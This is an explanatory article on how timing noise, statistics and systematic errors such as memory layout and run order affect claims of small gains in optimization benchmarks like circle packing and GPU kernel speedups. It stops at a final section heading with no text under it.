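# Measurement noise and the statistical significance of small gains in optimization benchmarks

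## Optimization scores and what a small gain can claim

An optimization benchmark is a set of tasks in which a person or an AI system tries to improve something, for example by making a program faster, a schedule tighter, or a packing denser. Each task comes with an evaluator, a program that checks an attempt and scores it. Unlike most tests, an optimization task has no known best answer, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score. The attempt under test is the *candidate*, and the program or score it has to beat is the *baseline*. When the score is a running time, the usual measure of a gain is the *speedup*, the baseline's runtime divided by the candidate's. A speedup of 1.02 is a gain of two percent.

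A speedup of 1.02 is hard to interpret. The candidate may be a lasting improvement, or the processor may have run a little cooler during the candidate's turn, in which case a second test could reverse the result. Statistics can help distinguish these cases, but the reader first needs to know what kind of number the score is and what the person reporting the gain means by it.

### Tasks without a known best score

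*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 156 computer-science problems, sets three conditions for an open-ended optimization problem. There must be no practical method that computes the best solution for every *instance*, or concrete test problem. A program must be able to check any proposed solution and grade its quality on a scale instead of passing or failing it. And a generator must be able to supply fresh instances, so that a solver cannot prepare for the exact test. One of the tasks is to pack polyominoes, shapes made of unit squares, into the smallest possible grid, and the score is the share of the grid that the shapes cover. A human expert scored 87 percent, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, scored 47 percent. Both packings were valid, and nobody knows how far 87 percent is from the maximum.

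Requiring a generator is stricter than common usage, since many well-known open problems consist of a single instance. Without this requirement, the description fits three rather different kinds of task.

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. The evaluator, as in the benchmark KernelBench, checks that a candidate kernel gives the same output as PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and then times both. A scheduling heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which machine gets the next job. Its evaluator might generate a few hundred random job lists, apply the rule to each and average the capacity left idle. A geometric construction is an arrangement of shapes, such as 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1. The circles can differ in size but can't overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii.

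### Exact scores and noisy scores

An exact score depends only on the candidate and the scoring rule, so scoring the same circle packing twice gives the same result to the last digit. A noisy score also depends on something that changes between evaluations, such as the state of the machine or the draw of test instances. Two timings of the same kernel, for example, almost never agree to the last digit. The scheduling heuristic's score can be exact or noisy. If the heuristic makes no random choices, it gets the same score every time on a fixed list of jobs, but a different score on a newly drawn list.

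Benchmark designers can partly control how much timing noise affects scores. On their algorithmic problems, Mang and colleagues generally treat runtime as a limit and leave it out of the score, so that a higher score reflects a better strategy rather than more computation. As a side effect, small fluctuations in speed mostly don't affect the score unless a program finishes close to the limit.

Even a very small gain can count when the score is exact, as the packing of 26 circles shows. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and an evaluator scores each new version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reported a packing with a sum of radii of 2.635, where the best value they knew of was 2.634. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives AlphaEvolve's result more precisely as 2.63586276, which makes the gain roughly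 0.07 percent. The exact margin is uncertain because, according to Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, the older public list gave only three decimals and no coordinates. But whether the compiler of that list rounded the digits or cut them off, an entry of 2.634 stands for a packing below 2.635, so AlphaEvolve's packing beat the listed record, and repeating the measurement would not change the result.

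Checking such a claim takes only arithmetic. For a circle with center (x, y) and radius r, four inequalities keep it inside the unit square: r ≤ x, r ≤ 1 − x, r ≤ y and r ≤ 1 − y. For each pair of circles, another requires the squared distance between the centers to be at least the square of the sum of their radii. For 26 circles, that makes 104 + 325 = 429 inequalities. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) verified all of them for the current best packing, treating its 50-decimal coordinates as exact fractions to avoid rounding. The radii sum to 2.6359830849.

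Even an exact score depends on an agreed rule for what counts as a valid packing. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, lets circles overlap or stick out of the square by up to 0.000001, while AlphaEvolve's own check allows neither, so strictly speaking the two are solving different problems. Shrinking every radius by 0.000001 makes a packing that relies on the tolerance valid under the strict rule and lowers its score by 0.000026. The best packing of Wang and colleagues, at 2.63598308, leads AlphaEvolve's by about 0.00012, so it would still lead after this reduction. But it leads the 2.63598283 of ShinkaEvolve, a similar system from the company Sakana AI, by only 0.00000025, about a hundredth of the reduction. A lead this small counts only if the same rule checks both packings. Agarwal's certificate, which agrees with 2.63598308 in every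 printed digit, shows that the higher value is attainable with no tolerance.

A record also depends on what other people have submitted. Packomania raised its entry for 26 circles to 2.635983084918 on 27 July 2026, and five days later its keeper reassigned the credit to a researcher who had published earlier, leaving the score unchanged. In August the same table added a packing of 27 circles from an AI agent at the technology company Cognizant (2026), which beat the old record by about 0.023 percent. None of these packings has been proved optimal. Because the combined area of the circles cannot exceed 1, the radii of 26 circles sum to at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. Agarwal's preprint lowers this bound to 2.717, which is about three percent above the best known packing. Nobody knows how much of that gap better packings could close.

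Exact gains can also be as large as two percent. Novikov and colleagues report a procedure that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers, where repeated use of Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs 49. Both figures are counts, so the gain is the same on every computer. Whether a program that uses the new procedure runs two percent faster can only be determined by timing it, and timings are noisy. On a kernel that takes 100 microseconds, a gain of 0.07 percent, the relative margin of AlphaEvolve's circle packing, would save 0.07 microseconds, and two runs of an unchanged program can easily differ by more than that.

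### Four meanings of "two percent better"

A developer who reports that a new kernel is two percent better may mean any of four things, and evidence that supports one may not support another.

The most modest reading of a small gain is that the candidate beat the baseline in this session. This claim requires correct outputs, timings for both programs and a summary that the developer chose in advance, such as the average. If the candidate's average is lower, the claim is true without a statistical test, but it does not imply that the candidate will win in later sessions.

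Usually people want to know whether the candidate will be faster in future runs on this machine. The developer then has to show that the gap is large compared with the scatter of repeated timings, and that it reappears after a restart or on another day, because some conditions stay fixed for a whole session and may favor one program.

A claim that the candidate is faster on other machines and inputs must be tested on them. Even ten thousand timings on one processor don't show how fast the candidate will run on another model. The test inputs should also be ones that the search for the candidate never used, since a program can be overfitted to the inputs used to score it. When Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve a rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications, they collected realistic input shapes from the kernel's users, used half in the search and kept the other half for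 the test. They tested a scheduling heuristic for Google's data centers on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, and measured its effect again after deployment.

The most ambitious claim is that the agent or search procedure that produced the candidate is better than a rival. One good candidate is weak evidence for this, because most such methods make random choices and a second run would produce a different program. A *seed* is the number that fixes those choices. Supporting the claim requires several runs of each method with different seeds, on several tasks, using comparable resources. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with three seeds and reported both the mean and the best score. Novikov and colleagues also used three runs when they switched off parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. Three runs are few, but they give some idea of how much the scores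 vary.

For an exact score the first three readings largely merge, since a packing of 26 circles that fits into a square on one computer fits on all of them. The score still doesn't settle the claim about the method. For 32 circles AlphaEvolve reached 2.93794. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote the problem as a set of equations and inequalities, gave it to two unmodified general-purpose solvers, and obtained 2.93957. A table in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) puts a later version of AlphaEvolve at 2.939572, level with the solvers. All these scores are exact, but the ranking of the methods depends on which version of AlphaEvolve is compared. It may also depend on running time. The packing program from ThetaEvolve needs about 3 seconds to find its solution and ShinkaEvolve's needs about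 75, for scores that first differ in the sixth decimal place.

### The basic statistics, on ten timings per program

When scores are noisy, getting from "faster in this session" to "faster on this machine" requires a few statistical terms. Suppose a developer times a baseline and a candidate ten times each and gets the following results, which are invented for this example.

| Program | Ten timings, in microseconds |
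|---|---|
| Baseline | 100, 101, 103, 99, 102, 101, 104, 100, 110, 100 |
| Candidate | 98, 101, 105, 100, 97, 102, 99, 100, 99, 99 |

| Statistic | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 102.0 | 100.0 |
| Median | 101.0 | 99.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Coefficient of variation | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Standard error of the mean | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 99.7 to 104.3 | 98.4 to 101.6 |

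The *mean* is the sum of the timings divided by their number. The *median* is the middle value after sorting or, with ten timings, the midpoint between the fifth and the sixth. Without the baseline's one slow run of 110 microseconds, its mean would drop from 102.0 to 101.1, while its median would stay at 101. The speedup is 1.020 as a ratio of means and 1.015 as a ratio of medians, so a developer who computes both and reports the larger adds half a percentage point to the claimed gain without changing the program.

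The *standard deviation* measures how widely single timings scatter. It is calculated by squaring each timing's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of timings and taking the square root. For the baseline, the squares add up to 92, so the standard deviation is the square root of 92/9, or 3.2 microseconds. Dividing this by the mean gives the *coefficient of variation*, or CV, here 3.1 percent. Because the CV is a percentage, it can be used to compare the noise of a kernel that takes microseconds with that of a program that takes minutes.

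The *standard error*, often confused with the standard deviation, measures how far off the mean is likely to be. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of timings, which here is 3.2/√10, or 1.0 microsecond. Taking more timings shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly the same, because it does not make the machine steadier. Halving the standard error takes four times as many timings. The formula assumes the timings are independent, meaning one slow run does not make the next more likely to be slow.

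A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. For ten timings, the 95 percent interval extends 2.26 standard errors to either side of the mean, a multiplier that comes from Student's t-distribution. If the developer repeated the whole experiment many times and the assumptions held, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true mean. The most important interval here is for the difference between the two programs. Their means differ by 2.0 microseconds. The standard error of that difference combines the errors of both means, √(1.01² + 0.71²), or about 1.24, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6 microseconds. The timings are compatible with a candidate slightly slower than the baseline or one more than four percent faster.

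The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two programs have the same true mean runtime. The observed gap is 1.6 standard errors, and Welch's t-test, a standard test for two groups with unequal scatter, gives a p-value of about 0.13. So if there were no true difference, about one session in eight would still show a gap of 2 microseconds or more. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant. With forty timings per program and the same means and standard deviations, the p-value would be about 0.002.

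The calculation behind 0.13 assumes that the two programs are equally fast, so 0.13 is not the probability that the candidate is no faster, and 0.87 is not the probability that the gain is real. Those probabilities depend on how often such candidates are truly faster. Suppose that ten of a hundred rewrites of a program are truly faster, the other ninety don't change its speed, and the test detects five of the ten. Chance alone will give four or five of the ninety a p-value below 0.05, and about two of those will look like speedups. The developer then has about seven significant speedups, and nearly a third of them are not real, even though the threshold was 5 percent.

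The p-value also doesn't measure the size of a gain. With enough timings, an improvement of a tenth of a percent can have a p-value of 0.001. A high p-value doesn't prove that two versions are equally fast, either. At 0.13, the interval above still includes a gain of four percent. The calculation covers only error that varies from one timing to the next. If the processor ran cooler throughout the candidate's ten timings, the formula doesn't account for it, and thirty more timings under the same conditions would only make the p-value smaller.

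## Run-to-run variation in measured runtime

In the example above, ten timings of an unchanged baseline ranged from 99 to 110 microseconds. Timings of real kernels also vary, by anything from a few hundredths of a percent to more than ten percent, depending on how long the kernel runs, what else the machine is doing and how the benchmarking script is written. A developer who knows the sources of this variation can often remove much of it before turning to statistics.

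### What happens when a script times a kernel

Most of a benchmarking run is preparation. Before timing starts, the script loads its software libraries, compiles the candidate into instructions for the graphics processor, generates inputs, and compares the candidate's output with a reference. In a typical 2.6-second run reported in *KREX* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), loading and compiling took 81 percent of the time, the correctness check took 10 percent, and the timed loop took 8.5 percent, or 0.22 seconds.

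Preparation that finishes before timing starts doesn't affect the score, but some preparation happens only when a kernel first runs. In an example from Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, the first call to a matrix multiplication took 2,775.5 microseconds and the second took 22.4, because the first call also loaded the library's kernels. Including that first call among a hundred timings would more than double the mean, to about 50 microseconds.

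Scripts therefore run the kernel several times without timing it, which is called warming up. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) describes a protocol with 50 warm-up runs, enough for loading, automatic tuning and the caches to settle. In *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark in which language models speed up code in whole repositories, the script keeps running the program until the CV of the latest timings falls below a threshold or the script reaches a maximum number of runs. This detects a slow start but can miss gradual drift. If a program slows by five percent over a thousand runs, any ten consecutive timings will still look stable.

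After the warm-up, the CPU launches the kernel by sending a request to the GPU. As Speechmatics, a speech-technology company, explains in a guide to GPU timing, the CPU then continues queuing kernels without waiting for the result. A timer on the CPU would therefore stop before the kernel finishes. To measure the full runtime, the script can either make the CPU wait until the GPU has finished or have the GPU record a timestamp before and after the kernel.

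According to *KernelFoundry* (2026), the command that makes the CPU wait also adds significant overhead when the kernel is very fast. Korolev (2026) found a related problem in *What Irregularity Costs*, which compared versions of a 3D-reconstruction kernel in three programming languages. A CPU thread that waits too long goes to sleep, and waking it takes roughly 130 microseconds. These wake-ups affected one version more often than the others and made its slowest runs look four times slower than they were, although the kernel's own speed was steady. Korolev solved this by timing several launches together and dividing the total time by the number of launches.

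AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* (2026) describes two ways of timing a kernel. For kernels written in the language Triton, the script records a series of launches that the GPU can replay without a separate request from the CPU for each one. It makes the series long enough to last about a millisecond, measures the time of 100 replays, and reports the average time per call. For another group of kernels, it takes one timestamp before 100 launches and one after, and divides the difference by 100. The second method is simpler, but it produces a single number, which doesn't show how much the individual runs varied.

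Measured runtime also depends on the state of the cache, a small, fast memory on the GPU that holds recently used data. When a script launches a kernel repeatedly on the same input, later runs can read from the cache instead of the slower main memory. leimao points out in *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement* that a real application might supply new data each time. To imitate that, the script can flush the cache before every run by overwriting it with other data. Whether to flush the cache depends on the application, but both programs in a comparison have to be measured the same way.

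A large gain can persist despite differences in flushing. *SANTA++* (2026) presents a faster way to compute attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. A check with two flush sizes and two test cases gave speedups between 1.38 and 1.41, so the method is clearly faster under all of these conditions. But the highest speedup is about two percent above the lowest, so changing the test conditions alone shifted the result by as much as the small gains developers often report.

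### Clock speed, CPU threads and other jobs

A GPU raises its clock speed when it is cool and has power to spare, and lowers it otherwise. According to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026), the clock typically varies by 5 to 15 percent between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. Korolev saw it climb 80 percent within one session, from 1,575 to 2,842 megahertz. In *SANTA++*, where the clocks were free to vary, all 60 timing runs drifted by more than five percent between their first and second halves.

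Developers can reduce this variation by locking the GPU's clock frequency. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* recommends a frequency that the GPU can sustain under load, because a GPU can't hold its peak frequency for long and a lock at that level would fail partway through. The candidate and the baseline then run at the same frequency even if they run hours apart. Locking may not be an option on a shared GPU, because it affects every user. Feng and colleagues leave locking to whoever operates the machines.

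The CPU can affect measured runtime even when the script takes its timestamps on the GPU. Many candidates consist of several kernels in a row, and if another program occupies the CPU core that launches them, the GPU sits idle until the next kernel arrives. The CPU's clock speed also changes with load. NVIDIA's *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications* lists this as a cause of unstable timings and demonstrates it with an empty kernel, whose measured time is all overhead.

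Feng and colleagues measured how much CPU interference adds to reported kernel times. Their system, KREX, lets many benchmarking commands share a GPU and reserves it for a single command only during that command's timed loop. They calculated how much longer each command's reported kernel time was than when it had the GPU to itself, then took the 95th percentile of these percentage increases. With sixteen commands sharing an H20, an NVIDIA data-center GPU, and their kernels allowed to run simultaneously, the 95th percentile was 23.87 percent. Keeping the other commands off the GPU during the timed loop reduced it to 4.63 percent, and also pausing their CPU work reduced it to 2.45 percent.

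Unprotected sharing inflated measured times much more without the side-by-side mode. The 95th-percentile inflation was 154 percent on the H20 and 150 percent on AMD's MI308X, so one command in twenty reported a kernel time at least two and a half times the correct one. In an extreme case from Korolev, an unrelated job on the same GPU raised a measured time from 0.044 to 4.455 milliseconds. Korolev writes that even this wrong time looked like a plausible result.

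Smaller distortions can change which candidate wins. In the KREX study, one AI agent wrote several versions of the same kernel. When no other jobs were using the GPU, the fastest version took 49.0 microseconds and the second fastest took 50.3. When 64 agents shared the hardware without protection, the first measured 53.9 microseconds and the second 49.3, so an agent relying on these measurements would have kept the slower kernel. Sharing reversed six of the ten pairwise rankings among the versions, while a second run without sharing reproduced the original order. The second version also measured two percent faster on shared hardware than alone, which delays from other jobs cannot explain.

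### Minimum, median and mean

Most of these disturbances, such as a late launch or a competing job, make a kernel slower. Timings therefore tend to cluster near the minimum time the kernel needs to do its work, with a long tail of slow runs. Changes in clock speed are a partial exception, since they can change that minimum.

Che and Peng (2026), in *KernelBrain*, measured the slow tail of runtimes for kernels that their AI agent had optimized. Each kernel ran on an NVIDIA A100 without competing jobs. They divided the 95th and 99th percentiles of the runtimes by the median, so a ratio of 1.10 means the runtime at that percentile was 10% longer than the median.

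| Kernel | Smallest input, 95th percentile | Smallest input, 99th percentile | Largest input, 95th percentile | Largest input, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 1.135 | 1.254 | 1.051 | 1.070 |
| Attention | 1.017 | 1.180 | 1.012 | 1.015 |
| Matrix-vector product | 1.090 | 1.112 | 1.022 | 1.029 |
| Linear layer with ReLU and division | 1.041 | 1.049 | 1.040 | 1.049 |
| Softmax | 1.019 | 1.032 | 1.004 | 1.011 |
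| Grouped convolution | 1.013 | 1.025 | 1.033 | 1.034 |

The tail was shorter on the largest input than on the smallest for four of the six kernels. It hardly changed for the linear layer and grew for the grouped convolution. Slow runs can be rare. On the attention kernel's smallest input, 95 percent of runs took at most 1.7 percent longer than the median, but the slowest one percent took at least 18 percent longer.

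Che and Peng warn that such tails can reorder candidates that are close together. They compute speedups from means, which slow runs raise. For RMSNorm, a normalization step in language models, the slowest tenth of the runs on the smallest input adds at least 1.2 percent of the median to the mean. The effect largely cancels in the speedup if the baseline has the same tail, but not if one program happens to have more slow runs than the other. Suppose a kernel takes 50 microseconds and an occasional wake-up adds 130. With four delayed runs in a hundred, the mean is 55.2 microseconds. With five, it is 56.5, which is 2.4 percent higher even though the kernel is the same.

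A few slow runs barely change the median. Feng and colleagues timed a roughly 30-millisecond kernel 896 times while other commands competed for the CPU. The 95th percentile of single timings was 840 microseconds above the kernel's normal time, compared with 264 microseconds when each measurement was the median of ten timings. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* takes the median of 200 timings in each of ten rounds, then the median of the ten results.

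A median can still jump when the timings form two clusters. Suppose a kernel takes 50 microseconds at a high clock speed and 55 at a low one. If 49 percent of the runs are slow, the median is 50, and if 51 percent are, it is 55. Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, found that even the median and a mean that leaves out the extremes fell into two clusters across repeated experiments. They recommend the minimum instead. If disturbances only add time, the fastest run has the smallest error and should be nearly the same in every experiment. They make an exception for errors in the timer itself, which can make a very short run look too fast.

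*The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) objects that using the minimum runtime works only if the noise is sparse, meaning that it leaves many runs unaffected, and memoryless, meaning that a disturbance in one run doesn't change the chance of one in the next. GPU clocks violate the second condition, because a hot processor stays hot for many runs. A script might then never record an undisturbed run, or the fastest run might come from a brief moment at a peak clock speed that the GPU can't sustain. The minimum also tends to fall as the number of runs grows, which favors whichever program the developer timed more often.

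The best summary depends on what the developer wants to know. The minimum estimates how fast the kernel is when nothing interferes, and the median describes a typical run. The mean is the right basis for estimating total runtime on a server that runs the kernel a million times, because the total includes the slow runs. But the estimate is good only if the slow runs on the test machine resemble those on the server. Sometimes slow runs come from the kernel itself, for instance when its threads compete for the same memory locations, and then the median can hide a real weakness. Korolev reports the median together with the 95th and 99th percentiles, which shows readers both typical and slow runs.

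For the ten invented timings from the previous section, using the minimum gives a speedup of 1.021, slightly more than using the mean or the median. This difference is one more reason to choose the summary statistic before measuring.

### How much an undisturbed timing varies

On a quiet machine, the variation can be tiny. In *From Roofline to Ruggedness*, Chatterjee (2026) timed matrix multiplications (GEMM) on an Intel Arc B580 graphics card, where making one matrix 128 columns wider can change the speed by 30 percent. To check whether such jumps were noise, Chatterjee ran multiplications of five sizes 50 times each, starting a new process every time. The coefficient of variation (CV) was between 0.04 and 0.10 percent, and the fastest and slowest runs at each size differed by at most half a percent.

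The jumps are therefore real. Two of the five multiplications differed only in width, at 3,096 and 3,168 columns, and ran at 70.5 and 81.8 trillion operations per second. This 16 percent gap is more than a hundred times the coefficient of variation of either. The gap arises mainly because the GPU divides a matrix into fixed-size tiles and wastes work on partly empty ones when the width isn't a multiple of the tile size.

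Chatterjee also reports a CV of 4.2 percent between configurations in a wider sweep. One table in the paper labels this figure measurement noise, but after the 50 repeat runs Chatterjee attributes it to real differences between configurations. The figure appears to come from timing memory reads rather than whole multiplications, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 0.04 to 0.10 percent. The 16 percent gap is better evidence that a performance landscape can be rugged without being noisy.

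Measurement order can also produce a false pattern. When Chatterjee timed memory reads for one matrix size after another, the reads sped up over the series, with a drift of 43 percent, probably because the GPU had stored more and more of the addresses it needed. This made reading a matrix look faster when the other matrices were larger. The pattern disappeared after Chatterjee shuffled the sizes.

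A single graphics card running one well-tested kernel is a favorable case. For a more varied case, Feng and colleagues recorded more than 20,000 benchmarking commands from AI agents that optimize kernels and replayed them on H20 and MI308X GPUs. They ran commands twice, each time with exclusive use of the GPU. The table gives the 95th percentile of the increase in reported time from the first run to the second.

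| GPU | Kernels longer than 1 ms | Kernels shorter than 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.9% | 12.1% |
| AMD MI308X | 3.2% | 7.6% |

On the H20, one in twenty short kernels ran more than 12.1 percent slower the second time, although the code and conditions were the same. A developer who treated the second run as the baseline and the first as an improved version would have reported a speedup of at least 1.12. Averaging within one command does not remove this variation, because each command normally already reports a summary of many launches, such as their median. For kernels that run longer than a millisecond, a two-percent difference is larger than the variation between most repeat runs on the H20, but not on the MI308X.

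The same variation affects rankings. Feng and colleagues ranked all the candidates that an agent had written for a task, repeated the measurements without any sharing, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The median across tasks was 0.820, which means that the second ranking reversed about nine percent of the pairs if no candidates are tied. Under unprotected sharing the value dropped to 0.432, or about 28 percent of pairs reversed. Candidates that differ by one or two percent are the most likely to trade places, while a candidate twice as fast as the rest will almost always stay ahead.

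The scatter within one session can also make a measurement look more precise than it is. One of Korolev's tests took 0.047 milliseconds in the first pass and 0.060 in each of three later passes. Comparing the 95th percentile with the median within each pass flagged eight of the ten test cases but missed this one. Korolev therefore ran the whole set of tests three times and reported medians. Repeating the whole set exposes a change like this, but not an error that is the same in every pass.

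### Why KernelBench made its problems longer

Short kernels have noisier runtimes because some sources of variation don't shrink with runtime. In *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications*, Nava Garcia and Reguly (2026) list launching, synchronization, scheduling and limited timer resolution. They measured kernels from scientific simulations on five GPUs, five times per configuration, and found that short kernels could have a large coefficient of variation (CV). A one-microsecond fluctuation is about 8% of a 13-microsecond runtime, but only about 0.01% of a 7-millisecond runtime.

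According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, dozens of tasks in the two easier levels of the original KernelBench ran for only microseconds on an NVIDIA H100, so launching the kernel could take up most of the measured time. For the new version, the lab enlarged the inputs of these tasks and shrank those of the slowest ones, aiming for between 1 and 15 milliseconds per task. The upper limit keeps the whole benchmark fast enough to be practical. The runtime of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Summing the elements of a matrix went from 0.0148 to 5.41 milliseconds, and multiplying two square matrices went from 0.347 to 3.81.

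Longer problems reduce noise and make the speedups more accurate. Suppose 8 of the original 13 microseconds for ReLU were launch overhead. A candidate that did the remaining work in half the time would take 10.5 microseconds and score a speedup of only 1.24. With the same overhead on the 6.97-millisecond version, it would score almost exactly 2.

The disadvantage of a larger problem is that it may benefit from different optimizations. A small input may fit in the cache, while a large one must be read from main memory, so the fastest kernel for one may not be the fastest for the other. AMD's replay method avoids this by keeping the input small and repeating the kernel until the series lasts about a millisecond. This removes most of the launch overhead from the measurement, but an application that launches the kernel one call at a time still incurs that overhead. The difference hardly matters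 for many applications because, as Nava Garcia and Reguly point out, a short kernel has little effect on a program's speed unless its runs add up to a large share of the total time.

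## Errors that more repetitions do not remove

Korolev's repeated passes exposed an error because it changed from one pass to the next. A *systematic error* shifts every repetition the same way, so repeating the measurement neither reveals it nor averages it out. Suppose a baseline and a candidate both take 100 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The benchmarking script, however, copies the input inside the timed region for the baseline only, which adds 2 microseconds to every baseline timing. The true difference between the programs is zero. If the means and standard deviations come out at their expected values, the developer gets these results:

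| Timings per program | Measured difference, in microseconds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

With ten timings per program, the confidence interval for the difference still includes the true value, zero. With a thousand, the interval is narrow enough to exclude zero, so a two-percent gain that does not exist appears statistically significant. The expected squared error of the measured difference is b² + 2s²/n, where b is the systematic error, s the standard deviation of a single timing and n the number of timings per program. More timings shrink only the second term. Going from 100 to 1,000 timings per program lowers the typical error, the square root of this sum, from 2.04 to 2.00 microseconds.

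Whether an error is systematic depends on whether its cause changes between repetitions. Room temperature, for example, hardly changes during a ten-minute session but varies a good deal over a year. A developer who can't eliminate the cause of an error can therefore try to expose both programs to it equally, or vary it on purpose so that the error becomes ordinary scatter, which averaging reduces.

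### Memory layout

A program's speed depends partly on where its code and data sit in memory. For example, a short loop that fits in one line of the processor's cache can run faster than the same loop spread over two. Much of this layout stays the same from run to run, so a thousand runs can all be faster or slower because of it.

In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether the compiler gcc produces faster programs at optimization level O3 than at O2. They timed the twelve C programs of SPEC CPU2006, a standard processor benchmark, at both levels. They then varied two factors that should have been irrelevant, to measure how much those factors changed the results.

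One factor was the link order, the order in which the linker joins compiled files into one program. They built perlbench, which runs Perl scripts, in 33 different link orders and timed each build five times per optimization level. On an Intel Core 2 processor, the speedup from O3 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10, depending only on the link order. (Elsewhere the paper puts the spread at 0.15 instead of 0.18.) Most programs were less sensitive, and the median spread across programs was 0.02 on the Core 2 and 0.08 on an older Pentium 4.

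The other was the size of the Unix environment, a block of settings such as the user's name. The system places this block in memory ahead of the stack, where a program keeps its local variables, so a longer setting moves the stack. Lengthening a variable that the program never used made the O3 speedup vary between 0.91 and 1.07 for perlbench, and between 0.88 and 1.09 for the fluid simulation lbm. The median spread from changing the environment size was 0.01 on the Core 2 and 0.04 on the Pentium 4. When the researchers forced the stack to start at the same address, the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another part of memory.

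Repeated runs of perlbench in any one environment agreed closely, so the error did not show in the confidence intervals. A developer who used a single setup would have seen a precise, reproducible speedup or slowdown, depending on the setup. Averaging over many programs did not remove the error either, since the mean speedup of the whole suite still varied by 7 percent across 66 layouts.

Mytkowicz and colleagues therefore randomized the setup. They combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 combinations, and estimated the O3 speedup at 1.007 ± 0.003. The average gain is below one percent, yet a single setup could have shown a loss of 8 percent or a gain of 10 percent. The narrow interval is more trustworthy because the layout changed between measurements, but it covers only the two causes that the researchers varied, on one machine.

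Curtsinger and Berger (2013), in *STABILIZER*, automated this approach. Their tool repeatedly moves a program's code, stack and heap (the memory that a program requests while running) to new random positions during a run. The run's total time is therefore a sum over many layouts. Such sums tend to follow a normal distribution, which standard tests such as the t-test and the analysis of variance assume. On SPEC CPU2006, compiled with LLVM, they found a significant effect of O2 over O1 but could not distinguish the effect of O3 over O2 from random noise. This doesn't contradict the 1.007 for perlbench, which comes from another compiler and a single program.

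Stabilizer has a median overhead of just under 7 percent, several times a two-percent gain. It slows both versions, but the developer is then comparing them in a form that nobody will run.

It is also debatable whether layout luck should count as an error. The newsletter *Musings on computer systems* gives the example of a change that speeds up related programs by 5 percent on average but slows one program by 3 percent, every time, because it happens to shift some unrelated data. The slowdown is real for a company that ships exactly that program, but for someone deciding whether to adopt the change in general, such as a compiler developer, it is an accident that the next edit may undo. A talk at the European LLVM Developers Meeting, *Towards ameliorating measurement bias in evaluating performance of generate code* (2016), argued that compiler developers should describe the speed of generated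 code by a distribution, since even a clearly beneficial optimization often slows some benchmarks. All of these results concern CPU programs, so the size of layout effects in GPU kernels is a separate question.

### Running order and temperature

If a developer times all the baseline runs before the candidate runs, any drift during the session appears as a difference between the programs. Suppose the processor warms up steadily, so that each run takes 0.1 microseconds longer than the one before. The developer times one program ten times as the "baseline", starting at 100 microseconds, and then ten more times as the "candidate". The means are 100.45 and 101.45 microseconds, so the candidate appears about one percent slower even though it is the same program.

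Alternating baseline and candidate runs reduces the gap between their means to 0.1 microseconds. That gap remains because the candidate always runs one step later. Reversing every second pair (baseline, candidate, candidate, baseline) cancels the drift exactly, giving both a mean of 100.95 microseconds.

Real drift is rarely this regular, and a fixed order can coincide with a periodic disturbance, such as a background job that starts on every second run. Abedi and Brecht, cited in *Duet Benchmarking* (Bulej, Horký and colleagues, 2020), compared identical alternatives and showed that regular interference can look like a difference between them. They recommend a random order. This works best in long experiments, because with few runs a random order can by chance put most of the candidate's runs late in the session. Alternation also leaves carry-over effects. If the baseline heats the chip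 more than the candidate does, and the candidate always runs right after the baseline, the candidate starts on a hotter chip and looks slower than it is.

Changing the order of the runs can't correct for a temperature that affects the two programs differently. Mytkowicz and colleagues note that room temperature influences the CPU's clock speed, and therefore whether the processor is relatively better at running programs that mostly calculate or programs that mostly wait for memory. Suppose a baseline spends 50 microseconds calculating and 50 waiting for memory, while the candidate spends 70 and 28. At full clock speed the speedup is 100/98, or 1.02. If the clock drops by 10 percent and memory speed stays the same, the baseline takes 105.6 microseconds and the candidate 105.8, so the gain disappears. Both measurements are correct for their temperature, but even perfectly alternated runs in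 a cool room would not show what happens in a warm one.

### Faulty timers and unequal treatment

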